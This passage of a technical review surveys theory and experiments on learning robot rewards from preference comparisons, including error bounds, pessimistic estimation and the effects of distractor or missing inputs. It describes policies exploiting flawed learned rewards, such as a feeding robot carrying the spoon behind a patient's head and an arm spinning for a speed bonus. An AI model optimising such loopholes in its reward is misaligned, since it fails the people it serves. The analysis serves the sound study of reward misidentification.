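Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn this limit into an inequality. Their subject is language models, where the learned reward scores a prompt together with a response, but the argument carries over to a robot's states and actions. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{learned}}(\pi)$ for the average true and learned reward under policy $\pi$. Then

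$$|J_{\text{learned}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)| \le C(\pi)\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{p_\pi(x)^2}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}}$$

$L$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the kind of data used to fit it. The sum runs over all situations $x$, and $p_\pi(x)$ and $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ are the shares of time that the policy and the data spend in each. $C$ equals 1 if these shares match in every situation. It grows quickly when the policy spends its time in situations that are rare in the data, because the denominator $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is small there.

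Divide the feeding task into two situations, spoon in front and spoon behind. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose the learned reward is exact in front and 0.5 too high behind. A policy that spends half its time behind the head will then look 0.25 better than it is:

| Share of the data behind the head | Average squared error $L$ | $C$ | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.005 | 3.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
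| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 15.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing most of the runs that go behind the head from the data makes the learned reward look twenty times more accurate but doesn't help the patient. When such runs are scarce, few test pairs reveal the reward model's errors on them, and the model has little data from which to learn to avoid those errors, so high test accuracy offers little reassurance.

If the data contained no such runs, $C$ would be infinite and the inequality would guarantee nothing. Tang and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In feeding, random arm movements could in principle take the spoon anywhere within reach, so $C$ is probably finite but enormous. A test accuracy of 97.6% isn't enough to calculate the bound, because $L$ measures distance from the true reward, and preference labels don't reveal that distance. The inequality is also only an upper limit, so a policy can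 move far from the data without harm if the learned reward happens to be accurate in the states it reaches.

More comparisons of an earlier policy's behavior may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the same shift in language models and argues that a reward model fitted to an earlier policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning that it may not approach the right value however much data it uses.

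### Pessimistic estimates

Fitting a reward by making the recorded labels as probable as possible is called *maximum likelihood*. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that it can succeed as an estimate and fail as a guide to action. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta^*$ their true weights. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights, and let $\Delta\phi_i$ be the difference in features between the two options in comparison $i$. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, they show that with high probability

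$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\Delta\phi_i\big)^2} \;\le\; \text{constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted gap between two options that someone compared, and it shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. A similar bound holds for whole runs, with the features summed over the steps.

The feeding example fits this form if the features are $y$ and $|y|$. The true weights are then $(0,-1)$, the learned weights are $(1,0)$, and the error between them is $(1,1)$. When the spoon moves in front of the face, $y$ rises by exactly as much as $|y|$ falls, so the error multiplied by the change in features is zero in every comparison. The left side of the inequality is therefore zero, a perfect result. But at 40 centimetres behind the mouth, the same weight error makes the reward 80 points too high.

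A reward estimate can also be badly wrong when an option appears in only a few comparisons. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1, and only one comparison in the data set involves B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses B anyway with probability 0.27. If that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate gives B the highest reward the model allows, and a policy that follows the estimate picks B. Thousands of comparisons among the other options don't change this, so the average loss stays at about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which the maximum likelihood policy loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one.

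Their remedy is to judge each policy by the worst reward that remains plausible. The method first collects all weights close enough to the fitted ones, given the comparisons, into a *confidence set*. It then gives each policy the lowest value that any weights in the set would assign to it, and selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In symbols,

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \theta\cdot x_\pi \;=\; \hat\theta\cdot x_\pi \;-\; f\,\sqrt{x_\pi^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}x_\pi}$$

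$\Theta$ is the confidence set, $f$ is its size, and $x_\pi$ is the policy's average features measured from a fixed reference point. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared options differed in each direction, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse defined. The first term on the right is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty that is large for policies whose features lie in a direction where the compared options hardly differed.

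For the spoon, suppose the confidence set contains just the two rewards $y$ and $-|y|$. The run that stops at the mouth earns −30 under both, so its pessimistic value is −30. The unfamiliar run that goes behind the head earns +40 under one and −80 under the other, so its pessimistic value is −80. The robot therefore stops at the mouth, even though the labels are the same as before and still don't show which reward is right.

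With a pessimistic estimate, the bound on the loss depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy, so they need not cover every bad behaviour a robot might find. Zhu and colleagues tested this on their four-option case with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating the test 100 times at each size. With more comparisons, the fitted weights became steadily more accurate on the compared pairs, but the policy based on them stayed bad. The pessimistic policy's loss went towards zero. The feeding data look favourable by this standard because they include expert runs in which the spoon stops at the mouth.

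Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, extend pessimism to tasks with many steps in which the learner sees only a label for the whole run. For a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and $n$ recorded runs, the gap to the best policy is at most of the order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}$$

where $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the data do. Again only the best policy's coverage matters. They prove the bound for numerical scores of whole runs and show that preferences lead to the same dependence on $H$, $C^*$ and $n$. For numerical scores, they also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, and that compared with a separate reward for each step, a single label per run costs an extra factor of $H$.

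For a 200-step feeding run scored from 0 to 200, getting within 20 points of the best possible total would take about four million runs of data, even with ideal coverage and assuming the constants omitted from the formula equal 1. The largest feeding dataset had 324 runs. Worst-case estimates like this are usually too high, and the feeding labels had no noise, but the theory doesn't guarantee that 324 runs are enough for pessimism to work.

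It also depends on the confidence set containing the true reward. If the only available feature were $y$, without $|y|$, the comparisons in front of the face would determine its weight precisely. The method would then assign little uncertainty, and so little penalty, to a position 40 centimetres behind the mouth. A set of neural networks that all extrapolate the same straight line would also underestimate the uncertainty there. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable with a neural network, so practical penalties on unfamiliar states only approximate it.

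Pessimism also cannot supply good behaviour that the data lack. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower limit, which depends on coverage, on the error of any method that uses only comparisons collected in advance. Even good coverage is not always enough. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a run succeeds only if every step does, and the learner sees only whether the run succeeded. Any method may then need a number of runs that doubles with each additional step, reaching about a million for 20 steps.

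### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a poor policy in the time available. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to small gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure because it depends only on the order of two outputs. A reward model that scores a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.499 ranks them as correctly as one that scores them 1 and 0, but it gives the training algorithm very little signal to shift the policy towards the good response.

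Razin and colleagues measure the variance of the learned reward across the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as this variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of a million, this lower bound rises by a factor of 100. In a simplified setting, they show that a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Their experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters support the link between low variance and slow improvement. Because the variance depends on the policy, a reward that works well for one policy can work badly for another.

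Slow optimisation doesn't explain why the spoon ended up behind the head in the feeding task, because training easily raised the learned reward there. It may explain the HalfCheetah result with the largest dataset, where the runner scored badly even under its own learned reward. Poorly tuned training settings could also have caused that result, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

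## Which properties of the robot's inputs lead to a wrong reward?

The reward network has to fit every preference label using only the numbers it receives at each step. An irrelevant number gives it an extra way to fit the labels, and leaving out a relevant one can make it fit them for the wrong reason. Tien and colleagues tested both effects by changing the inputs, fitting a new reward and training a new policy on it. They also gave the reward network for the scratching task one complicated feature as a precomputed input, and they varied the size of the network.

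### Distractor features

More than half of the inputs in each main task are distractors:

| Task | Distractors | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 21 of 40 | Position and orientation of the spoon, position and orientation of the head, angles of the arm's seven joints |
| Itch scratching | 23 of 42 | Orientation of the tool, position of the itch, positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist, angles of the arm's seven joints |
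| Reacher | 8 of 13 | Sine and cosine of both joint angles, coordinates of the target, speeds of both joints |

Some non-causal inputs contain the same information as causal features. In Reacher, the joint angles determine the fingertip's position, so together with the target's coordinates they determine the fingertip's distance from the target. The network also receives the difference between the two positions, which is enough to calculate the distance. But it can use both sources, and a combination that fits the recorded runs may give the wrong reward elsewhere.

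The scratching task has a similar redundancy. The formula for its true reward uses the itch's position, yet the researchers count that position as a distractor, presumably because two causal inputs already determine it: the tool's position and the difference between tool and itch.

In Reacher, the researchers removed the distractors in stages. With 7,140 comparisons, the trained arm's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors that remained. Removing all eight greatly improved performance and slightly raised accuracy on held-out pairs, so the recorded runs contained some evidence that the distractors were irrelevant, but not enough to stop the network from using them. Tien and colleagues cite a similar effect in imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's actions directly and can perform worse when it has more information.

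The spinning arm shows how a very weak correlation can cause such a serious failure. Suppose the learned reward is correct except for a bonus of 0.01 per step for each radian per second of joint speed. If the joints rarely turn faster than 5 radians per second in the recorded runs, the bonus rarely exceeds 0.05 per step. A bonus this small can reverse the order of two runs only if their true rewards are nearly equal, so test accuracy stays high. But an arm that spins at 100 radians per second gets a bonus of 1 per step. Staying 0.2 units away from the target reduces its reward by only 0.2 per step, so the arm gets a higher learned reward for spinning than for reaching the target.

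The true reward penalises torque at both joints, so the torque needed for the spin should have made it less attractive. The learned reward also penalised torque at the joint that produced the spin, but its bonus for speed outweighed the penalty. At the other joint, it rewarded torque at almost every step.

Joint speed is an especially harmful distractor because the policy can push it far beyond its recorded range. The target's coordinates are less of a risk because the arm can't move the target. If the learned reward only added a bonus for a target further to the right, every behaviour in that run would get the same bonus, so the best behaviour wouldn't change. The number of distractors is therefore only a rough guide to the danger. A designer who can't remove them all would do well to first remove those the robot can change most.

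Removing the distractors did not help in the feeding task. The researchers explain that the main error there involves a causal feature, the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions, which remains in the inputs after all the distractors are removed.

Their measurements of distribution shift also show no benefit from removing the distractors. They estimate the *KL divergence* between the recorded runs and the trained policy's runs. It is zero when both contain the same states and actions in the same proportions, and it grows as the two become easier to tell apart. In feeding, the estimate was 4.7 with the distractors and 7.0 without them, so the policy strayed somewhat further from the data once they were gone.

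Feeding may also have failed to improve because the baseline already succeeded in nearly every run. The baseline's divergence, 4.732, is the same as that of the feeding policy that succeeded in 97.3% of runs. If that policy was also the baseline here, removing distractors could hardly have improved it, and the robot can't often have been carrying the spoon behind the patient's head. The signed difference is a good explanation for the failure in the main results, but it may not be what limited this comparison.

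### Missing causal features

A robot may also lack an input that matters to the person. For their main feeding experiments, Tien and colleagues added food measurements to the simulator's default inputs. In a separate experiment, they fitted a reward without these measurements, and the policy trained on it succeeded in 4.0% of runs, compared with 97.3% when the reward network received all the causal features.

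The robot without the food measurements brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but did not keep the food on it. Its reward network had put too much weight on one joint angle and two components of the action. It also gave a large weight to one coordinate of the difference between the spoon and mouth positions, but that coordinate is causal, and the network with all the inputs weighted it similarly.

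A small example shows how a missing input leads to weight on a joint. Suppose the true return of a run is $-D-50S$, where $D$ is the spoon's total distance from the mouth, and $S$ is 1 if the food falls off and 0 if it doesn't. The network receives $D$ and the angle $J$ through which the wrist turns, but not $S$. In the recorded runs, the food falls off only when a random action turns the wrist by 10 degrees. The network can then fit the labels perfectly with $-D-5J$:

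| Run | $D$ | $J$ | Food falls off | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, careful | 30 | 0 | no | −30 | −30 |
| Recorded, wrist turns | 25 | 10 | yes | −75 | −75 |
| New, spoon rushes to the mouth | 15 | 0 | yes | −65 | −15 |

The third robot holds its wrist still but moves so fast that the food flies off. The learned reward scores this run above the careful one because its inputs don't include whether the food was lost.

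More labels wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake. Suppose someone adds a recorded run in which the food falls off while the wrist is still. A network that receives $S$ can use that run to learn that the spill matters and the wrist doesn't. Without $S$, the network receives two runs that look almost the same and a label that strongly favours one of them, which is hard to distinguish from a labelling error.

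### Why the policy needs less information than the reward

A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of runs even though it had no information about the food. The missing measurements therefore ruined reward learning but hardly affected control.

When the robot trains on the true reward, it can learn to avoid spills without observing the food, because the simulator tracks the food and lowers the return whenever some falls. The policy only has to repeat the movements that led to high returns, and those depend on things it can observe, such as the positions of the spoon and head. The food starts on the spoon in every run, so the same careful movement generally keeps it there. A policy without food measurements can't react if the food does slip, but a well-trained robot rarely needs to.

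A learned reward replaces the simulator's reward, so it must score a spill lower than a successful feeding, even when the arm moves in much the same way in both. If it doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, a policy trained on it can't learn to either, because the learned reward is the policy's only feedback during training.

This does not mean that a good reward was impossible. Tien and colleagues point out that a reward that depends only on the available inputs could still produce good feeding. One can construct such a reward from the successful policy. Write $\pi(s)$ for the action that this policy takes in state $s$, and let

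$$r(s,a) = -\lVert a - \pi(s) \rVert$$

A robot that maximises this reward copies the expert policy exactly, and the reward can be computed without measuring the food. This reward might also rank the recorded runs fairly well, since they differ mainly in how often the robot ignored that policy and acted at random. But many other rewards would also fit the labels, and the fitting procedure doesn't favour this one. The researchers describe learning the best reward when causal features are unobserved as a wide open problem.

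Robots outside a simulator will usually be unable to sense some of what people base their preferences on. A person who watches a feeding robot can see the food, hear the spoon touch a tooth and remember how the last mouthful felt. The robot may not have sensors for any of these. If it doesn't, its reward network has to predict the person's preferences from joint angles and positions instead.

### The two success rates for feeding

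Tien and colleagues do not explain why this 97.3% is so far above the 60.3% in their main results. The cause is probably a larger reward network. If only the reward with all the inputs used the larger network, some of the difference between 4.0% and 97.3% could come from network size rather than from the missing inputs.

Even so, network size probably does not explain most of the difference. The smaller default network in the main results still produced a policy that succeeded 15 times as often as the one without food measurements. Withholding those measurements also increased the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7, by far the largest change in any of these experiments.

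### Features that matter only in combination

In the scratching task, the reward network failed even with all the necessary inputs. A valid scratch combines contact near the itch, movement and limited force, so the value of each input to the person depends on the others. Moving the tool by two centimetres is useful only on the itch. A little force is necessary for contact, but too much makes the scratch invalid.

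A large enough neural network can represent these conditions. But each label covers two whole runs, so the network has to learn both the definition of a scratch and which steps meet it.

The learned reward was much simpler than the true one. Its response to each input stayed roughly constant throughout a run, when it should have changed with the situation. The commands for the last two joints and two coordinates of the difference between the tool and itch positions had significant positive weights.

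Constant weights on joint commands may explain why the robot turned in circles. A command is positive when the joint turns one way and negative when it turns the other. Suppose the learned reward adds $0.1c$ for a command $c$. If the robot scratches with a forward stroke at +1 and a return stroke at −1, it gains 0.1 and then loses 0.1, so the two cancel. If it keeps turning the joint at +1, it gains 0.1 at every step, or 20 over a run of 200 steps.

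To test whether the combination itself was the obstacle, the researchers added an input called "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just performed a valid scratch. The trained policy improved sharply. They had already tried adding comparisons, enlarging the networks and removing distractors, but none of these had produced a robot that scratched successfully.

Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout a run, and that this keeps it from learning a relation among many variables that each matter only in a certain context. The result with the indicator supports this explanation. The indicator can be calculated from inputs the network already had, so it adds no information and only removes the need to combine them.

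The indicator is less useful as a remedy, because to compute it a designer has to specify how close the tool must be, how far it must move and how much force is acceptable. This is probably the hardest part of the scratching reward to write by hand, and avoiding such formulas is a main reason to learn from preferences. But the experiment suggests that the designer could define a few meaningful events and let people's choices determine how much each event matters. The corresponding change in feeding would be to give the network the straight-line distance between spoon and mouth, which can't become negative when the spoon passes the mouth.

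Distractors may still have mattered in the scratching task. The divergence was 15.6 without the indicator and 8.570 with it. In the distractor comparison, it was 18.7 with distractors and 8.570 without them. The two 8.570 figures probably come from the same policy, whose reward network had the indicator and no distractors. If so, removing the indicator or adding the distractors back increased the divergence by a similar amount, and the indicator alone might not be enough for a reward network that still receives all 23 distractors.

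### A scratching task with two inputs

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) simplifies both the inputs and the task. In its version of itch scratching, the state includes only the tool's position relative to the itch and the force the tool applies. The reward network also receives the robot's action. A program marks runs as better when the tool gets close to the itch and presses with less than a set force. The robot doesn't have to move the tool between contacts, so it could meet these criteria by resting the tool gently on the itch.

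The robot also learns differently. It first records 2,500 runs and uses them to fit a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To choose an action, it draws many action sequences, uses the model to predict where each one leads, and keeps those with the highest learned reward. It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again from the new state. A person compares runs that the model predicts, so the robot can ask about a dangerous movement without making it.

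After 80 comparisons and 8 further runs, this robot had an average true reward of −26.9. PEBBLE, an earlier preference-learning method without a dynamics model, reached −46.1 with the same number of comparisons and 100 training runs. Both averages come from only four test runs, with standard errors of 6.8 and 1.4. PEBBLE also had 150 exploratory runs at the start, for a total of 250, compared with 2,508 for the new method. The new method therefore needs fewer runs only if the robot can reuse its dynamics model for many people, which Liu and colleagues suggest it could.

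It is hard to tell how well the better robot did the task, because Liu and colleagues report no success rate for scratching and no score for a robot trained on the true reward. The better robot's score of −26.9 could be close to the best possible result or far below it. It can't be compared with the −47.2 that the main study reports for scratching, because the two true rewards measure different things.

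The result fits the idea that a short list of relevant inputs makes a reward easier to learn, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Liu and colleagues also made the task easier, replaced policy training with planning, and collected comparisons while the robot was learning. If the planner found a loophole in the learned reward, the resulting behaviour could appear in a later comparison and be ranked lower. The program that answered the comparisons also skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. A fairer test would train both of their methods on the same simplified task, once with the two state inputs and once with the full list.

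### Network size

A larger reward network can represent more complicated relations, such as a reward that rises until the spoon reaches the mouth and then falls, but it can also represent many more wrong rewards that fit the same labels. In feeding, the default network has about 13,600 adjustable weights, while a network with three layers of 256 units has about 142,000.

Tien and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each network and dataset size. Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, performance rose at first as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. With small datasets, larger networks tended to make the policy worse. The researchers don't find this surprising, because larger networks generally need more data. In the scratching task, a larger network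 was not enough for the robot to succeed.

These results don't support a general claim that larger networks are harmful. The abstract of the study's first version comes close to that claim, listing larger model capacity among the factors that can worsen the failure, along with distractors, labelling errors and missing inputs. In the abstract of the 2022 workshop paper, Tien and colleagues go further, calling reward learning "highly sensitive and non-robust to spurious features and increasing model capacity". The narrower claim in the detailed discussion of network size, that a larger network does not necessarily lead to a better policy, fits the mixed results much better.

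If network size explains the rise from 60.3% to 97.3% in feeding, it helped much more there than removing the distractors did. In scratching, the change that helped was defining the relevant event for the network.

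## What changes when the preferences come from real people?

In Tien and colleagues' main experiments, a program answered every comparison by picking the run with the higher true reward. People answer less reliably and may not compare runs by adding up rewards. If the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices badly, the robot can learn a wrong reward even from complete inputs.

### Four simulated users

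To test the effect of unreliable answers, Tien and colleagues added two numbers to the Bradley-Terry formula, a rationality constant $\beta$ and a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(B) - G(A))}}, \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a run. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the run with the higher score $G$. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss, at $\beta = 1$ the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model (if $\gamma = 1$), and an infinite $\beta$ gives the error-free labels of the main experiments. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes earlier steps count for less. The researchers then simulated four users, each with a single fault:

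| Simulated user | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Follows the formula with $\beta = 1$, so it errs mostly when the runs are about equally good |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both runs score below a threshold |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1 |

The short-sighted user might better be called forgetful, because earlier steps count for less. In a feeding run of 200 steps, the last step counts in full and the first counts for about 14%. Spilling food at step 190 carries 90% of the usual penalty, while spilling it at step 20 carries 16%. This user would therefore tend to forgive a robot that makes a mess early and finishes neatly.

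The random-choice user gives the wrong answer 38% of the time when the returns differ by 0.5, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The recorded runs ranged from expert to completely random, so most pairs probably had a large gap. This user mislabeled only 2.7% of the pairs in the medium dataset (about 195) and 2.9% in the large one (about 1,500). The mistaken user makes more errors, and worse ones, because it is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a close one.

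Noise in the labels made misidentification worse. The trained policies did much worse than with error-free labels, but test accuracy stayed high. For the random-choice and skipping users, it was at least as high as with error-free labels. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than rewards learned from less data with an accuracy of 98.5%.

The researchers also measured how far two learned feeding rewards were from the true one, using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. On the recorded runs, the reward learned from the random-choice user was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the runs from policy training it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). The noise therefore made the learned reward less accurate in states that the test pairs hardly covered.

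### Why a few wrong labels might matter

It is surprising that the random-choice user does any harm, because with $\beta = 1$ this user chooses exactly as the fitting formula assumes. According to Skalse and colleagues' theory, such a user should even be better to learn from than an error-free one. But the theory assumes that the learner sees every possible pair many times, and in these experiments each pair had only one label.

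Distractors seem to be part of the explanation. In feeding, noise and distractors together caused a large loss in performance. The KL divergence between the recorded runs and the trained policy's runs shows a similar pattern:

| Setting | Error-free labels | Random-choice labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, with distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | 6.8 | 8.9 |
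| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Label noise almost tripled the divergence on the feeding task when the distractors were present, but barely changed it when they were absent. A network can't fit a wrong label using only the causal features, because the other run was better by those features. But if the runs also differ in seven joint angles and the position of the head, the network can often fit the label with some combination of these, which then gives the wrong reward on unfamiliar runs.

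Tien and colleagues conclude from these figures that noisy labels push the policy further from the data. The divergence was higher with noise in three of the four rows, but slightly lower in Reacher with the large dataset.

They also found that adding more noisy comparisons appeared to make the policy worse, although the proportion of wrong labels hardly changed. They don't explain this result. Random errors normally average out as data accumulate, so more data should have helped. The extra labels are not independent, since the large dataset has 2.7 times as many runs as the medium one but 7.3 times as many labels, and each run's peculiarities recur in hundreds of pairs. This would explain why more data helped little, but it's harder to see why it would hurt.

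The skipping user gives no wrong answers, but it also loses information because it skips every comparison between two bad runs. Suppose the robot spills the food in one run and presses the spoon into the patient's face in the other. If the user skips this comparison, the network has to estimate which run is worse without a label, and a policy in training may well have to choose between them.

These users are still easier to learn from than many real people would be. Each has only one fault, and none is biased about a particular feature. A real person might, for example, dislike seeing the arm near their eyes, regardless of how well it feeds them.

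### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

More data can average out random errors, but it only reinforces errors that follow a pattern. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of the person has to be. It studies *demonstrations*, where a person performs the task and the robot infers a reward from the person's actions. The robot assumes that a person with reward parameters $\theta$ follows a policy $\tilde\pi$, but the person actually follows $\pi^*$. The paper compares the KL divergence between the two policies with the error in the inferred parameters.

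Their first result shows that a small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, who is most likely to act as in the demonstrations, and whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

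In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter $\theta$ near 1 means that the person likes high numbers, and a $\theta$ near 0 means that they like low ones. But people who like very low numbers are also a billion times more likely to pick a number in one tiny interval than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never pick from it, so the model describes them almost perfectly. If the interval lies around 0.9 and the robot sees only one choice, 0.9, it infers that the person likes high numbers. Someone who knew about the quirk would infer the opposite, because only people who like low numbers are drawn to that interval.

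Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the proof places the quirk exactly on the actions in the data. Their second result excludes quirks of this kind. It requires that, for every possible action, the logarithm of the action's probability curve downwards in $\theta$ by at least some amount $c > 0$. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Both the person and the model have to meet this condition. The error is then bounded on average over data sets:

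$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred ones, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The bound is linear in the divergence, so halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. For instance, with $c = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.4 on average.

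For particular biases, they bound the divergence as well. If the person discounts the future by a factor $\gamma^*$ and the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This can be very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, it equals 900, which guarantees almost nothing.

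The experiments are more encouraging than that number. In grid worlds and a version of Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. In one test, ten people flew the lander and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards this imitation. The inferred reward improved as they did so, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

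This is only modest reassurance for a feeding robot. The lander's reward had a single unknown number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, so there was no distractor to confuse it with. The theorem also assumes that the data determine the reward uniquely, but the feeding data hardly distinguished the spoon's signed position from its distance to the mouth. The likelihood barely curves as weight shifts between those two features, so any comparable $c$ for the feeding labels would be close to zero and the bound would be very large.

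Even a small error in the reward may be unsafe. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters because some environments amplify small disagreements between two rewards into large differences in performance. Reacher's spinning arm is an example.

### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

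The Bradley-Terry formula shows how strong this false evidence can be. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the flashy pack is worth 2 more to the shopper than the plain one, or 2 less. If the shopper saw both packs and bought the flashy one, the probability that it is worth more to them rises from 50% to 88%. If they saw only the flashy one, the purchase is no evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 50%.

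Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this mistake in grid worlds. Many did not change the robot's best policy, and under certain symmetrical conditions the harmful and helpful cases cancel out exactly. But in the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of the true reward. In one more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests a required stopping place. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person did not consider it and instead demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot treated this as evidence that the person had considered and rejected the safe route.

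Asking for comparisons removes much of this problem, because the robot has a record of which two runs it showed. But what the person saw in those runs is still unknown. If the camera angle hides the food that fell behind the chair, the person compares the runs as if neither had a spill. A similar mismatch occurs when people pay attention to only some features of a run.

### A known bias can be useful

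A robot may learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, but only if it knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several well-known biases, such as excessive optimism and an illusion of control, and measured how much probability the robot gave to the true reward after watching them. In small random tasks, for every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory (an account of how people perceive gains and losses), there was some strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

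Their driving example shows why a driver who looks only a short way ahead reveals more about what they want than a rational driver does, despite driving worse. A rational driver merges into the next lane whether or not they care about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. If the driver who looks only a short way ahead likes speed, they start to pass on the right because it gains them ground immediately. If they don't, they merge and stay in lane.

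When the robot made the usual assumption that a person is rational with some random noise, but the person was in fact biased, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias worked better than the usual assumption, even if the robot had the bias's exact strength wrong.

By this argument, the forgetful user in the feeding study needn't be a problem. One could put the same $\gamma$ into the fitting formula, so that it gives early spills less weight in predicting the labels. But it is hard to find out whether a real patient is forgetful, and how forgetful they are. Chan and colleagues' robots also had only 64 candidate rewards in the random tasks and calculated the probability of each exactly, whereas a neural network has no such short list.

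### People who judge by regret

A person may be consistent and attentive and still not choose by summed reward. Suppose they judge how well the robot acted given the situation it was in. A natural measure is *regret*, the amount of reward that the robot lost by not acting as well as possible. Write $V(s)$ for the highest total reward that the robot can still earn from state $s$. The regret of a clip is then

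$$\text{regret} = V(\text{first state}) - \big(\text{reward earned in the clip} + V(\text{last state})\big)$$

A robot that acts perfectly has a regret of zero, even if it started in a bad position and earned little.

Return to the spoon on a line, and suppose that it can move 10 centimetres per step and that each step earns the negative of the distance it ends at. Here are two short clips:

| Distance from the mouth | Summed reward | Best total before | Best total after | Regret |
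|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, then 30, then 20 | −50 | −60 | −10 | 0 |
| 0, then 10, then 20 | −30 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

In the first clip, the robot brings the food to the patient as fast as it can. In the second, it starts with the spoon at the patient's mouth and takes the food away. The second clip has the higher summed reward because the spoon is closer to the mouth on average, but a person who judges by regret prefers the first.

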